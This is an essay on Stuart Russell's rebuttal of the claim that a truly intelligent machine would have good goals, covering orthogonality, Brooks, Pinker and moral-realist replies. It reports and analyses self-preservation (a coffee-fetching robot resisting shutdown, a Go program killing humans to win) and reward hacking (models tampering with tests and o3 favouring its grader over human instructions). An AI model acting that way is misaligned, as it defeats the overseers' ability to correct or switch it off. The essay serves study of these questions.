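# Stuart Russell's reply to the claim that a truly intelligent machine would have good objectives

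## The claim and the terms needed to discuss it

Stuart Russell is a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, and the co-author of a widely used textbook on artificial intelligence. In *Human Compatible* (2019) he argues that the usual way of building AI will become dangerous as machines grow more capable, because people cannot write down completely and correctly what they want. In Chapter 6 he goes through the reasons critics give for not worrying, including the claim that a truly intelligent machine would not have bad goals.

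Russell reports the claim that a sufficiently intelligent system "will necessarily, as a consequence of its intelligence", arrive at the "right" goals by itself. In his book, the claim comes up as a fallback after he rejects two other ideas. The first is from Yann LeCun, then the head of AI research at Facebook, who had said that machines would have no instinct for self-preservation unless someone built one in. Russell answers that a machine will try to preserve itself anyway, as a means to whatever other objective it has. The second idea is to leave objectives out, but a machine with no objective has no reason to prefer one action to another. If intelligence did produce the right goals, the problem at the centre of Russell's book would largely disappear, and developers could get good behaviour simply by making machines smarter.

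Russell names nobody who holds the claim in this strong form, and the philosophers who come closest to it are more careful. *The Challenge of Value Alignment* (2021) lists Derek Parfit and Peter Singer as thinkers who hope that skill in reasoning about means might lead to moral insight, which is weaker than claiming that it must. Singer's own remarks on AI suggest that he does not think intelligence guarantees good goals, since he writes in *Doing the Most Good* (2015) that the risk lies in whether a machine will be "friendly to the idea of promoting wellbeing in general".

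The philosopher John Danaher (2014) writes in *Bostrom on Superintelligence (1)* that he may be "inclined to believe a certain version" of the argument that a superintelligent machine would discover moral facts and act on them. But he thinks the argument is uncertain enough that people should proceed as if it were false. The title of Steve Petersen's 2016 paper, *Superintelligence as superethical*, is a version of the claim.

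Häggström (2021) recounts a fuller argument by the philosophers Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*. In this argument, a superintelligent machine would outdo people in every domain that matters, including ethical reasoning. So a machine built only to make paperclips would work out how wrong it is to kill everyone for the sake of paperclips, and would change its goal to something more benign. Häggström doubts the last step.

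### Terms

Much of the dispute depends on what "intelligent" means. In *If We Succeed*, Russell (2022) says that a machine is more intelligent the better its actions can be expected to serve its objectives. He traces the idea to Aristotle's remark that people deliberate about means and not about ends. Perceiving, learning and reasoning count as parts of intelligence because they help a machine act successfully. The definition puts no condition on the objectives. Danaher gives the example of a person who wants above all to count every blade of grass in the world. Economists would generally call that person as rational as anyone else, while philosophers sometimes treat the desire itself as a failure of reason. Anyone who adopts the philosophers' sense can make the claim true by definition, but then it is an open question whether the machines that companies are building will be intelligent in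 that sense.

An objective, or final goal, is something a system pursues for its own sake. An instrumental goal is something it pursues only because it helps to achieve a final goal. A robot whose objective is to fetch coffee has a reason to stop people from switching it off, even though nobody gave it the goal of surviving, because it can't fetch coffee while it is off. Russell and the philosopher Nick Bostrom both expect capable machines to share many instrumental goals, such as self-preservation and acquiring resources, but they deny that a machine's intelligence determines its final goals.

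The standard model is Russell's name for the usual approach in AI, in which people specify a fixed objective and build a machine that optimizes it. A route planner is given a destination and a number to minimize, such as travel time, for each stretch of road, and it finds the route with the lowest total. In reinforcement learning, where a system learns by trial and error, the designer supplies a reward r for each step and a discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. The system learns to act in the way that maximizes the expected value of r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + … In both cases the objective comes from outside the machine, which uses its intelligence to achieve it.

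A superintelligence is an intellect that greatly exceeds human performance in virtually all domains. *Altruists Should Prioritize Artificial Intelligence* takes the term from Bostrom and counts writing novels and persuading people among those domains, along with calculus and chess. Russell warns against treating intelligence as a single scale on which machines overtake people. A search engine has a very good memory but cannot plan, and the reverse is true of a chess program. This does not defeat the claim that a truly intelligent machine would have good objectives, since its supporters can restate it for machines that are better than people at nearly everything.

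### Bostrom's orthogonality thesis

Russell opposes the claim with the orthogonality thesis, which Bostrom named in a 2012 paper and repeated in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. According to this thesis, "more or less any level of intelligence" can go together, "in principle", with "more or less any final goal". Orthogonal means at right angles. If we plot a system's intelligence on one axis and its goals on another at right angles to it, nearly every point represents a possible system. Russell sees the thesis as the same idea as David Hume's is-ought gap, which is that statements about what ought to be do not follow from statements of fact alone.

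The words "more or less" allow for some exceptions, and *Superintelligence 9*, a reading-group guide to Bostrom's book, mentions two. A very simple agent may be unable to hold a complicated goal, and an agent with desires about its own intelligence might alter that intelligence. Danaher gives the example of a machine whose final goal is to become stupid, which would not stay highly intelligent for long. These exceptions don't support the claim that Russell rejects, because they don't depend on whether a goal is good.

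The qualifier "in principle" matters more, because the thesis is about which minds are possible. Under the thesis, an agent could exist with nearly any combination of intelligence level and final goal. This does not imply anything about how likely each goal is in the machines people actually build, given the methods and data they use. Writers on the subject often miss this distinction. *The Challenge of Value Alignment* concludes from the thesis that nobody should expect any correlation between a machine's intelligence and its alignment with human values. *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes the thesis as making rationality and morality entirely independent dimensions. Myers and Everett (2026), in *Is an Intelligent Machine a Moral Machine?*, correctly note that the thesis is fully compatible with a positive correlation in practice.

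So the thesis, if true, refutes the claim as Russell states it, because his version includes the word "necessarily". A single possible machine that is both highly intelligent and badly motivated would be a counterexample. The thesis doesn't rule out the more modest claim that the intelligent machines people are likely to build will tend to have good goals. Judging that claim requires evidence about how those machines come to have their goals, which is why *Superintelligence 9* separately asks what kinds of general intelligence are plausible.

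### Two ways the claim could be true

The older argument relies on moral realism, the view that some moral claims are true whatever anyone thinks or wants. Danaher's account of it assumes that some true beliefs move whoever holds them to act in a certain way, and that a more intelligent being has more true beliefs. If moral truths are among the motivating ones, a sufficiently intelligent machine will find them and be moved by them. The argument needs every one of these steps. It requires that there are moral facts to find. It also requires moral internalism, the view that sincerely judging an act right necessarily brings some motivation to do it, because otherwise a machine could find the moral facts and not care. Danaher adds that even if the argument works, how safe people would be depends on what the moral truth turns out to be.

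Convergence is the claim that intelligent systems tend towards similar final goals, whether or not moral realism is true. An argument for convergence on good goals that doesn't rely on moral facts needs another basis, such as the demands of consistency, the advantages of cooperation, or the way people train machines. Myers and Everett cite a 2008 proposal by Mark Waser that AI systems under only mild constraints would converge on certain moral systems. The proposal relies on a principle from moral philosophy that any agent that acts must, to be consistent, respect the basic rights of other agents. This kind of argument starts from what it takes to be an agent, so it doesn't require the machine to detect moral facts. Similar goals could still be bad, so a defender of convergence has to show both that machines would develop similar goals and that people would want them to have those goals.

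The argument from moral realism and the argument from the benefits of cooperation fail for different reasons. An argument against moral realism doesn't refute the idea that cooperation is beneficial, and a machine's cooperation is not evidence of moral facts if it cooperates only while it benefits.

### Why the claim appeals

Russell writes that supporters of this claim about machines often appeal to a theory that more intelligent people have "more altruistic and lofty objectives". He suspects that this view "may be related to the self-conception of the proponents". This criticizes the proponents' motives, and Russell gives no figures on whether the theory is true.

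*AI Risk Skepticism* (2021), a survey of reasons for dismissing the dangers of AI, describes a historical version of the claim. Human societies became less violent and more inclusive as they advanced culturally and intellectually, and some writers expect the same of superintelligent machines. But this trend occurred in whole societies, whose institutions and wealth also changed, so it is weak evidence about how greater intelligence affects a single mind.

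A correlation among individuals would not settle much either, because it would carry over to machines only if its causes did, and machines may lack one of them. Myers and Everett point out that people depend heavily on cooperation, so it is often unwise for a person to disregard others. They also cite work on psychopathy which suggests that the correlation has exceptions even among people, since some are highly intelligent and understand moral norms quite well but do not feel moved to follow them.

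People readily infer morality from intelligence, whatever the facts about human altruism. Myers and Everett measured this tendency in nine preregistered studies, meaning that they publicly fixed their plans in advance. The studies measured what people believe about machines, not how machines behave.

| Study | Participants | What participants read about |
|---|---|---|
| Pilot A | 331 | Optimistic or pessimistic expert views of future AI |
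| Pilot B | 374 | One AI of high or low intelligence |
| Pilot C | 362 | A language model before and after a jump in intelligence or morality |
| Pilot D | 332 | The same, with an autonomous agent |
| 1a | 695 | A person or an AI, high or low in intelligence or morality |
| 1b | 739 | A person or an AI before and after a jump in either trait |
| 2a | 353 | A person or an AI, good or bad at achieving its goals |
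| 2b | 362 | A person or an AI before and after a jump in that ability |
| 3 | 365 | The same jump, with direct questions about what it would change |

These numbers add up to 3,913, but the paper's text gives a total of 3,895. The difference is too small to affect any of the results.

In Study 1a, British participants read about a man called Tom or a system called OmegaAI. The description said that experts had found the agent extremely high or very low in either intelligence or morality, and participants were told to take this as correct. They then rated the other trait on a seven-point scale. Among the 324 who read about intelligence, the highly intelligent agents got higher ratings for morality. The partial eta squared was 0.11, meaning that the described level of intelligence accounted for about 11% of the variation in ratings that the other factors in the design did not explain. Learning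 that an agent was moral also raised ratings of its intelligence, and this effect was somewhat larger (0.15).

In Study 1b, the same people rated an agent's morality before and after a breakthrough raised its intelligence from very low to superhuman. The breakthrough was a pill for Tom and an advance in machine learning for OmegaAI. Morality ratings rose, and they rose 0.89 points more for the AI than for the man. This is the opposite of what one would expect from the argument from cooperation.

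A smarter machine probably does know more about morality, and participants may reasonably have meant only that by "moral". Myers and Everett designed Studies 2a and 2b to separate moral knowledge from moral motivation. They told participants to think of intelligence purely as the ability to achieve whatever goal the agent has, which is close to Russell's definition. They then asked separately about moral competence (understanding norms, predicting good and bad outcomes, explaining why an act was wrong) and moral motivation (concern to avoid harm, to help others and to be fair). In 2a, intelligence had a very large effect on perceived competence, with a partial eta squared of 0.50, but it also raised perceived motivation (0.16). In 2b, the jump in intelligence raised the AI's perceived motivation by 1.07 standard deviations and the man's by 0.56.

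The result on motivation matters most, because the orthogonality thesis separates wanting to do right from intelligence. But all five main studies use an agent of very low intelligence as the comparison, and such an agent may seem too limited to care about anyone. Part of the rise could therefore reflect a belief that caring requires some minimum of mental life, rather than a belief that high intelligence makes an agent kind. This objection applies less to Pilots C and D, where the AI started out comparable to current models and participants still expected it to become more moral as it became more intelligent.

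In Study 3, participants expected the jump in intelligence to make the AI more trustworthy, by 0.78 standard deviations, but also more dangerous, by 0.46.

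## Russell's argument in 2019, step by step

Russell's case against the claim takes up about three pages of *Human Compatible*. Chapter 6, *The Not-So-Great AI Debate*, works through proposals for avoiding the dangers of AI, and on page 165 Russell reaches the proposal to avoid putting in human goals. He treats the idea that intelligence produces the right goals as a variant of it, since in both cases nobody would have to specify an objective correctly. His argument has five steps, which he does not number:

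1. Without objectives, no action is better than any other.
2. A machine cannot find out what its objectives should be just by observing the world.
3. A machine's skill and its objectives can vary separately.
4. A rational agent has no reason to give up its objective for the "right" one.
5. A "right" objective would have to be one that all species agree on, which is hard to imagine.

A machine could end up with good goals by starting with none and acquiring them, or by starting with some other goal and replacing it. Russell argues against both possibilities, then doubts that a right objective exists.

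### Starting without a goal

Russell writes on page 166 that a machine without objectives "may as well be a random number generator". It would have no reason to prefer a human paradise to a planet of paperclips. The paperclip planet, he adds, might be a utopia for the iron-eating bacterium *Thiobacillus ferrooxidans*, and unless human preferences matter in some way, nobody can say that the bacterium is wrong.

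Russell defines intelligence as success in achieving objectives. On that definition, a machine must already have a goal to be intelligent, so its first goal can't come from its intelligence. A defender of the claim can avoid this problem by supposing that the machine starts with a harmless goal, such as learning about the world, and later adopts a better one. The dispute is then about whether a rational agent would ever replace its goal.

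On page 167 Russell considers whether a machine could perceive its goals in the world, and he answers with Hume's is-ought gap. In his example, nobody can tell from a chessboard and pieces that the goal is checkmate, because the same set can be used for suicide chess, in which players try to lose their pieces, and for games that nobody has invented yet.

But a machine that watched people play would soon work out what they were trying to do, and Russell himself relies on this kind of learning. In a 2015 answer for the website Edge, he describes a household robot that learns how desirable coffee is by watching its owner make some in the morning. A note on page 315 of *Human Compatible* cites work by Rohin Shah and colleagues on inferring preferences from how people have arranged the world. But Russell says the household robot "is not learning to desire coffee", and no list of facts about its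 owner would logically require it to want coffee.

The chess example makes the point look easier to establish than it is, because the goal of chess is a convention and moral realists deny that morality is one. They can accept Hume's point that moral truths don't follow from physical facts and still hold that a thinker could learn them in another way, such as by reflection.

### A better driver goes to the same addresses

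Russell's main illustration of the orthogonality thesis, also on page 167, is a self-driving car. The owner can give the car any address, and making the car a better driver doesn't mean it will start refusing addresses divisible by seventeen. He says it is similarly easy to imagine giving a general-purpose machine almost any objective, such as calculating as many digits of pi as possible. Reinforcement learning already works like this, because the algorithms accept any reward signal.

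In the standard model, this step follows from the design, because people supply the objective. If an engineer multiplies every reward by −1, the same program will search just as hard for the behaviour that scored worst before. A better algorithm gets closer to the highest possible total reward, but it doesn't change what the reward measures. Some rewards are much harder to learn from than others, so a program that accepts any reward may still fail at many of them. That limits which combinations of skill and goal engineers can produce in practice, but it doesn't favour good goals.

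The car example is less convincing for machines with general intelligence. Nobody thinks that skill at driving would produce an aversion to multiples of seventeen. Defenders of the claim think that a machine with a broad understanding of the world would refuse to do serious harm, so a closer comparison would be a car that understands that its passenger is on the way to commit a murder. Russell would presumably say that this car would also drive on unless someone had given it an objective that the murder would frustrate. But he extends the point from cars to general intelligence on the grounds that such a machine is easy to imagine, which is weaker evidence than the way existing algorithms work. This step also applies most clearly to machines whose objective is specified separately from their abilities. If training shapes a machine's goals and abilities together, engineers can't assume that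 they can change one without affecting the other.

### Why a rational agent would keep its goal

The claim implies that a machine will abandon the objective it already has once it becomes intelligent enough. Russell says on page 168 only that it is hard to see why a rational agent would do this.

Suppose a machine values only paperclips. In this invented example, it expects to make 1,000,000 of them if it keeps this goal, and 10,000 if it rewrites itself to value human welfare. It would approve of the change afterward, but it has to choose beforehand, when it counts only paperclips, so it keeps its goal. It may know exactly how much better the rewrite would be for people, but that knowledge affects the choice only if it changes the expected number of paperclips.

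Suppose the machine is bad at forecasting and wrongly expects to make only 5,000 paperclips if it keeps its goal. It will then choose the rewrite, from which it expects 10,000. A more intelligent machine would correct the mistake and keep the goal, so in this case intelligence makes the good outcome less likely. The machine could still have reason to change its goal if doing so would produce more paperclips, for instance because people would otherwise scrap it. The argument assumes that a belief about what is right does not motivate the machine by itself, which moral internalists dispute.

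Russell gave a fuller version a year later in a podcast with the Harvard psychologist Steven Pinker, the Future of Life Institute's *Steven Pinker and Stuart Russell on the Foundations, Benefits, and Possible Existential Threat...* (2020). He said an agent has no reason to begin a process that will change its objectives, because it can expect that it won't achieve the ones it has now. He pointed out that the standard theory of rational choice, which John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern set out in the 1940s, requires only that an agent's preferences be consistent and doesn't explain how it might rationally come by them. The theory rules out preferring A to B, B to C and C to A, because someone with those preferences will pay a little for each swap and end up where they started, with less money. It allows an agent to prefer paperclips to everything else, as long as it does so consistently.

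Russell then admitted that human beings do change. People are not born with the preferences they have as adults, which he called a philosophical puzzle and "a real issue". He returned to it in *If We Succeed*, saying that such changes are hard to explain as rational because they make a person's future self less likely to satisfy their present preferences. He thinks people probably form their preferences partly by absorbing whatever preferences would explain the behaviour of those around them.

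Russell's argument covers only an agent that has a settled objective and decides whether to replace it. Children don't choose to acquire adult goals, and a machine's goals could also change without its choosing, for example when a company trains it further. Human development doesn't give much support to the claim Russell rejects either, since people can absorb bad preferences from those around them.

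### An objective that bacteria would accept

In his last step, on page 168, Russell argues that the claim presupposes a "right" objective "out there in the world". He says that humans, iron-eating bacteria and all other species would have to agree on it.

This is the weakest of the five steps, because it assumes that an objective can be right only if every species agrees to it. Moral realists would reply that disagreement doesn't make an objective wrong, and bacteria can't disagree anyway, because they have no opinions. An objective could also take several species' interests into account without any of them endorsing it. Russell may mean that a machine with no special tie to humans would have no reason to rank our interests above those of other species. That is a reasonable worry, but it suggests that the right objective might be bad for people, not that no right objective exists. In a note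 on page 314, Russell writes that giving every living animal equal weight in a machine's objective would be catastrophic, and he mentions that bacteria outnumber us by a billion trillion to one.

Russell's argument does not need this step if the previous one holds, because a machine with no reason to change its goal will keep it whether or not a better goal exists. But if moral knowledge can change what an agent wants, Russell needs to show that there are no moral truths to know, and his remark about bacteria does not show this.

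### Brooks: a machine that clever would understand the harm

Russell calls the roboticist Rodney Brooks the most explicit critic of the orthogonality thesis. In *The Seven Deadly Sins of Predicting the Future of AI*, Brooks (2017) quotes Russell's 2015 answer for Edge without naming him. Russell had written there that a paperclip machine might invent incredible technologies while its decisions remained "just plain dumb". Brooks replies that no such program could ever exist in the real world. He argues that a program smart enough to subvert human society in pursuit of the goals people gave it would have to understand the problems it was causing them.

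Brooks accepts that simpler systems can pursue badly chosen goals. After he buys an airline ticket, websites keep showing him ads for tickets to the same city, which he blames on a poorly designed measure of success. But he doesn't think such a mistake could persist in a machine with superhuman abilities.

Brooks and Russell use "dumb" differently. Brooks treats dumb decisions as a sign that the machine lacks ability. Russell, in the Edge answer, distinguishes being better at making decisions from making better decisions. The paperclip machine is excellent at finding actions that serve its objective, and its decisions are dumb only by the standards of people who want other things.

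Russell replies on page 168 that such a program is "inevitable", given how Brooks sets up the case. Brooks supposes that the best plan for achieving the goals people set will cause problems for people. Those problems must therefore involve things that people value but left out of the goals. The machine may be well aware of the problems, but nothing in its objective counts them as problems.

The reply works if Brooks means that understanding a harm is enough to prevent it. A note on page 313 describes his view as that a sufficiently intelligent machine "cannot help but pursue human objectives". But the sentence Russell quotes mentions only understanding, and Brooks also says that we "would never get to" a situation where such a program exists. That is partly a prediction about how people develop technology, which Russell's reply doesn't address. He assumes that the best plan is harmful and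 shows what follows, but he doesn't establish how often people would build a machine with such a plan and let it act.

Recent AI models provide a small test of whether understanding what people want is enough to make a machine act on it. Reward hacking means getting a high score in a way the designers did not intend, such as tampering with the automatic tests that check a program. Rogero (2026), in *The State of Reward Hacking in AI*, reports that models sometimes ignore instructions not to cheat even while referring to those instructions in their written reasoning. The report also describes a study in which OpenAI and the research group Apollo Research trained the model o3 on a set of assumptions about what its users, its developers and its grader wanted. When human instructions conflicted with the grader, o3 favoured the grader, and did so increasingly as training went on. These results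 support Russell, because the models had the relevant information and acted against it. But the results are still far from the case Brooks had in mind, and a model that repeats an instruction may not fully understand why people gave it.

### Pinker: weighing goals is part of intelligence

Pinker agrees with Russell that intelligence does not determine goals. In *Tech Prophecy and the Underappreciated Causal Power of Ideas* (2019), he says that "being smart is not the same as wanting something". But he calls the usual disaster stories self-refuting, including one in which a machine floods a town because its only goal is to maintain the water level behind a dam. In his view, these stories require engineers brilliant enough to build an all-powerful machine but foolish enough to give it control of everything without testing it. They also require a machine that can rewire brains but makes elementary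 mistakes about what people meant. Pinker argues that intelligence includes the ability to choose the action that best satisfies conflicting goals and to interpret a speaker's intentions.

Russell answers on pages 168 and 169 that weighing conflicting goals has been part of the standard model since the early days of decision theory. But the goals a machine knows about will not cover everything people care about, and nothing in the standard model makes it take the rest into account. He says less about intentions, but the same answer applies. Working out what a speaker meant is a skill, while wanting to do it is a goal, and Pinker himself says skills and goals are separate.

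In the Future of Life Institute conversation, Pinker argued from ordinary engineering. Car designers don't just give a car the goal of getting from A to B as fast as possible. They also install brakes, a muffler and a catalytic converter. He granted that a "super-optimizer" with a single goal would be a menace, but said it would be "self-evidently unintelligent". Russell objected that Pinker was using "intelligent" to mean behaving as we would wish. He added that the number of goals makes no difference, because any set of goals gives a machine a ranking of possible futures, and what matters is whether that ranking matches what people want.

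Adding goals to a machine's objective may not help. Suppose people care about eleven things, the objective lists ten of them, and the machine has limited resources to divide. If more of any listed thing always raises its score, the machine will spend nothing on the eleventh, because those resources would raise its score if spent on the other ten. This is true even if it balances the ten perfectly, which is the ability that Pinker describes. Russell said that optimizers typically push whatever their objectives omit to extreme values. His example was the colour of the sky, which appears on no list of human values because nobody is proposing to turn it orange with pink stripes. Many people would still be upset if a machine did so. The problem arises only where the omitted thing competes with the listed ones or gets in their way, but a machine with great power over the world would have many chances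 to make such trades.

Pinker's other defence was that sensible people test a system before they give it control. Russell answered that Intel had tested its Pentium chip on billions of multiplications and still missed an error in the circuit that did them. Testing a very powerful AI would be harder, he said, because the testers would have to simulate the world and all the ways the machine could use it. He also recalled LeCun telling him that only a very foolish developer would release a powerful system worldwide with the wrong objective. Russell asked about click-through, the rate at which users click on what a site shows them. LeCun said Facebook had stopped optimizing it years earlier because it was the wrong objective.

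That story answers Pinker's point about foolish engineers fairly well, although it also shows a company noticing its mistake and correcting it. By the end, Russell and Pinker disagreed mostly about how competent designers are and which risks deserve attention. Russell said he didn't find it particularly plausible that superintelligent AI would destroy humanity, since people would probably get early warnings and respond to them. Pinker thought the world's complexity, which makes failures hard to predict, would also make superintelligence hard to achieve. Neither argued that intelligence would give a machine good goals, though Pinker suggested that beings who have to persuade one another are pushed towards impartiality.

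### What Russell takes from his critics

On page 169 Russell says that Brooks and Pinker offer "some useful clues". It does seem stupid to us for a machine to change the colour of the sky and ignore obvious signs that people hate it. Russell says this is because we notice when other people are unhappy and usually want to avoid causing unhappiness, even if we didn't know beforehand that they cared about the sky. Humans care about other people's preferences and know that they don't know all of them. Russell proposes building both traits into machines.

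In *If We Succeed*, Russell describes an "assistance game", in which a person knows what they want and a robot has the job of achieving it without knowing exactly what it is. The robot starts with probabilities for what the person might want and updates them as it watches and listens. Such a robot never expects to lose by letting the person switch it off, and often expects to gain. Suppose it is considering an action that is equally likely to be worth +10 or −20 to the person. Acting at once has an expected value of −5, and doing nothing has a value of 0. If the robot waits for the person to decide, they will allow the action if it is worth +10 and switch the robot off if it is worth −20, so the expected value is half of 10, or 5. This calculation assumes that the person knows what the action is worth and chooses accordingly. A robot that was certain the action was worth +10 would gain nothing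 by waiting.

This proposal is consistent with Russell's argument against the claim. Intelligence helps the robot learn what people want, but the robot pursues what they want only because its designers gave it that objective. The reasoning about paperclips applies here too, to people's benefit, since a machine whose objective is to satisfy human preferences has no reason to replace it.

Changes in people's preferences also cause problems. Russell asks whether a machine should serve a person as they are in 2022 or as they will be in 2035. A machine might also gradually change what people want so that they are easier to satisfy. Russell told Pinker that no one can prevent this completely, because anything a machine does will affect human preferences somewhat, and that nobody yet knows which changes would be reasonable.

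## Moral-realist replies since 2019

Russell doubts that a right objective exists, but he does not prove it, and moral realists think there is one. The argument that Danaher outlined comes down to three premises:

1. There are moral truths.
2. A sufficiently intelligent agent would find them.
3. Finding them moves an agent to act on them.

Häggström, a mathematician at Chalmers University of Technology in Sweden, calls the combination of moral realism, moral cognitivism and moral internalism the "Moral Realism Tall Order". If all three are true, a superintelligence would act well whatever objective its makers had given it. He notes that philosophers dispute all three. By "moral cognitivism" he means that an intelligent enough agent can learn what the moral truth is, whereas philosophers normally use "cognitivism" for the view that moral statements express beliefs.

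Dung (2024), in *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?*, cites a 2020 survey of philosophers. Among specialists in metaethics, which studies the nature of morality, 65% accepted or leaned towards moral realism. Only 41% accepted or leaned towards internalism, while 45% favoured externalism, the view that someone can sincerely judge an act wrong and have no motivation to avoid it. The argument needs both realism and internalism, and at most 41% could hold both. The share is probably well below that, since Dung thinks realists are more likely than others to be externalists.

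The first premise contradicts Russell's last step, about bacteria, and the second answers his chess example. Realists still need the third to explain why a machine whose objective is to make paperclips would start pursuing something else.

### Would a superintelligence find the moral truth?

Sekatskaya (2026), in *Against Coercion*, compares moral truths with mathematical ones. A human, an AI and an extraterrestrial who each prove a theorem correctly get the same result. If moral truths are like this, she sees "a decent chance" that people and machines would come to agree on moral values. She is not certain, because what the moral truths are and how anyone discovers them are still open questions. Mathematicians can also check a proof step by step, but ethics has no comparable procedure that all sides accept.

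Current language models offer some support for the realist premise that a superintelligence would know what is right. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) cites their consistently high moral understanding as a reason not to assume that a superintelligence would have a primitive grasp of morality. But the models learned from human writing, so their answers mainly show how well they know what people think is right. The realist argument requires a machine that can also tell which of those opinions are true.

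The philosopher Peter Railton suggested in 2020 that moral learning and other kinds of learning may depend on each other. If so, developers could not easily remove a machine's responsiveness to moral considerations without damaging its general intelligence. Dung replies that the orthogonality thesis separates intelligence from final goals and allows a superintelligence to be excellent at moral reasoning. This answers Railton if "responsiveness" means recognizing moral considerations, but if it means acting on them, his hypothesis does challenge the thesis, and only evidence about how machines learn could settle it.

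### Does moral knowledge motivate?

*Meta-ethics and AI* (2026) defines internalism as requiring that moral judgements bring "at least a minimal motivation", so internalists need not think that the motivation is strong. Kant held a stronger view, which Müller and Cannon describe in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality* (2021) as the claim that greater rationality brings both better moral insight and better motivation to act on it. Hume held that beliefs alone cannot move anyone to act, because action also requires a desire. On his view, a machine with no desire to avoid doing wrong could believe that turning people into paperclips is wrong and do it anyway.

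Russell cites Hume's is-ought gap, which is about which statements follow from others, whereas Hume's theory of motivation is about what makes an agent act. Someone could accept the gap and reject the theory by holding that no list of physical facts implies that lying is wrong, but that anyone who comes to see that it is wrong will want to avoid it. So the is-ought gap alone can't show that a rational machine would keep its goal after learning moral truths.

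Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, says that the orthogonality thesis can draw support from Hume's theory of motivation but does not depend on it. Even if some beliefs motivate by themselves, he sees three ways in which the thesis could be true:

- An agent might have standing desires strong enough to override its other motives.
- High intelligence might not bring with it any of the beliefs that motivate.
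- People might be able to build a powerful system so alien that nothing in it clearly corresponds to human beliefs and desires.

The realist argument fails if internalism means only that moral judgements provide some minimal motivation, because a stronger desire can outweigh it. Suppose a machine's moral judgement gives it some motivation to spare people, but its desire for paperclips is a thousand times stronger. Internalism is true of this machine, but it still makes the paperclips. Realists therefore need the stronger version in Häggström's analysis, on which knowing the moral truth compels an agent to act on it. People often do things they believe are wrong, which counts against that version. Sekatskaya, who takes realism seriously as a route to well-behaved AI, also says that recognizing an obligation does not force anyone to fulfil it. In her view, a free agent must be able to do wrong.

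Bostrom's second possibility is that an agent could plan flawlessly but lack some faculty it would need to understand moral facts fully. This is harder to reconcile with the usual idea of superintelligence, because a machine that understood ethics less well than people do would fall short in a domain where a superintelligence is supposed to exceed them.

Dung argues that even strong internalism would not make people safe, because internalism is a claim about what counts as a moral judgement. A professor of ethics might give excellent advice and have no wish to follow it. Internalists usually accept that such a person could exist, but they deny that the professor sincerely judges anything to be wrong. They would likewise accept that a superintelligence could say "killing is wrong" and then kill everyone, and would deny only that it sincerely judged killing to be wrong.

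A realist could answer that this machine has not found the moral truth, so it is not a counterexample. But that makes the second premise much harder to defend, because intelligence would have to produce the right motivation as well as the right answers. A machine's faultless essays on ethics would no longer be evidence that it had found the moral truth.

*If Moral Realism is true, then the Orthogonality Thesis is false*, a forum post that readers were discussing in September 2025, makes a more modest case. It argues that superintelligent agents are likely to be moral, because intelligence tends to produce true beliefs, including moral ones, and believing that something is wrong is a strong motive against doing it. The author concedes that strong externalism would block the argument and that other motives could in principle outweigh the moral one. One reader objected that these are tendencies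 of unknown strength, so they do not show that such agents are likely to be moral. For illustration, if a superintelligence had an 80% chance of reaching the right moral beliefs, and those beliefs had a 60% chance of prevailing over its other motives, the chance of it becoming moral in this way would be 48%.

The post also exempts a weak form of the orthogonality thesis, which says only that at least one possible design is a highly intelligent paperclip maximizer. Its targets include the strong form, which Yudkowsky states in *Orthogonality Thesis*: giving an intelligent agent a particular goal is no harder than working out how to achieve that goal. Russell needs only the weak form to answer the claim that intelligence necessarily produces good objectives.

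Moral realists can accept orthogonality too, because even if there is an objective good, a capable machine might not pursue it. In describing the thesis, *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) lists "the objective moral good" among the final goals that training a very capable system does not guarantee.

### Müller and Cannon: two meanings of "intelligence"

Müller and Cannon challenge Russell's claim that skill and objectives can vary separately. They reconstruct the standard argument that AI could wipe out humanity as having two premises, and cite *Human Compatible* among their sources for it. The first premise is that superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect and would be out of human control. The second is the orthogonality thesis. Müller and Cannon think that both are true under the right interpretation but that "intelligence" means something different in each.

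Instrumental intelligence is skill at reaching given goals, which is how Russell defines intelligence. General intelligence is a wider ability, like that of humans, and it includes reflecting on the goals themselves. Müller and Cannon compare a foot soldier, who finds good ways to carry out an order, with a general, who must keep deciding which goals matter and may choose to lose a battle to win the war. They argue that a machine would need general intelligence to escape human control, but that orthogonality holds only for instrumental intelligence. They conclude that the argument for existential risk is invalid because it uses "intelligence" in two different senses.

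Müller and Cannon support this with the example of game-playing programs. A chess program that knows only the board is harmless. To become dangerous, it would have to start thinking about electricity, its opponents and its own survival. Russell's coffee robot does something similar when it realizes that it can't fetch the coffee if it is dead. Müller and Cannon ask why a machine that can think about such things would not also ask whether its goal is worth pursuing.

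Müller and Cannon imagine AlphaGo+++, a massively improved version of the Go program AlphaGo. According to the standard argument, it could think that it cannot win if someone turns it off, or that killing all humans would improve its chances. According to the same argument, it could not think that some things are more important than winning at Go, or that keeping a promise is better than breaking it. They say that this distinction looks arbitrary.

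Most of Müller and Cannon's division between accessible and inaccessible thoughts follows a principle, though. The program can reach the first two thoughts by predicting what would help it win. To think that some things matter more than winning is to rank one goal above another, and no prediction about Go can establish that ranking. Müller and Cannon do misclassify some thoughts. They list "consistent goals are better than inconsistent ones" as inaccessible, but the theory of rational choice that Russell uses already gives an agent reasons to keep its preferences consistent.

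Häggström replies that calling a thought accessible can mean either that an agent can consider it or that the agent will accept it. A superintelligent program can consider any idea that people can, but it won't accept all of them. For example, more intelligence makes an agent less likely to believe the false claim that the moon is made of green cheese. Whether the program accepts the statement that killing all humans has negative utility, everything else being equal, depends on what "negative utility" means. If it means fewer wins at Go, the statement is false, because the number of wins stays the same, and an intelligent program will reject it. If it means less pleasure and more suffering in the world, the program may well accept the statement and not care. Häggström concludes that instrumental intelligence is enough for both premises of the argument for existential risk.

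This answers the charge of equivocation unless the three realist premises are true, as Häggström admits. The evolutionary biologist Patrik Lindenfors had asked him why a paperclip maximizer could not recognize a worthier goal and adopt it. Häggström answered that such a machine would never have been a paperclip maximizer, since its real goal would have been to make paperclips until it found something better. In the 2021 paper he concedes "a bit of circularity" in this answer, because it assumes that a highly intelligent agent can have a stable final goal, which is part of what the realists deny.

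Müller and Cannon also discuss a machine that sees that its goals are wrong but has no motivation to change them. They say that anyone who defends the argument for existential risk by appealing to such a machine gives up the orthogonality thesis. Dung's reading of the thesis is more accurate, and it allows for a machine that understands ethics perfectly and ignores it.

### Why do people revise their goals?

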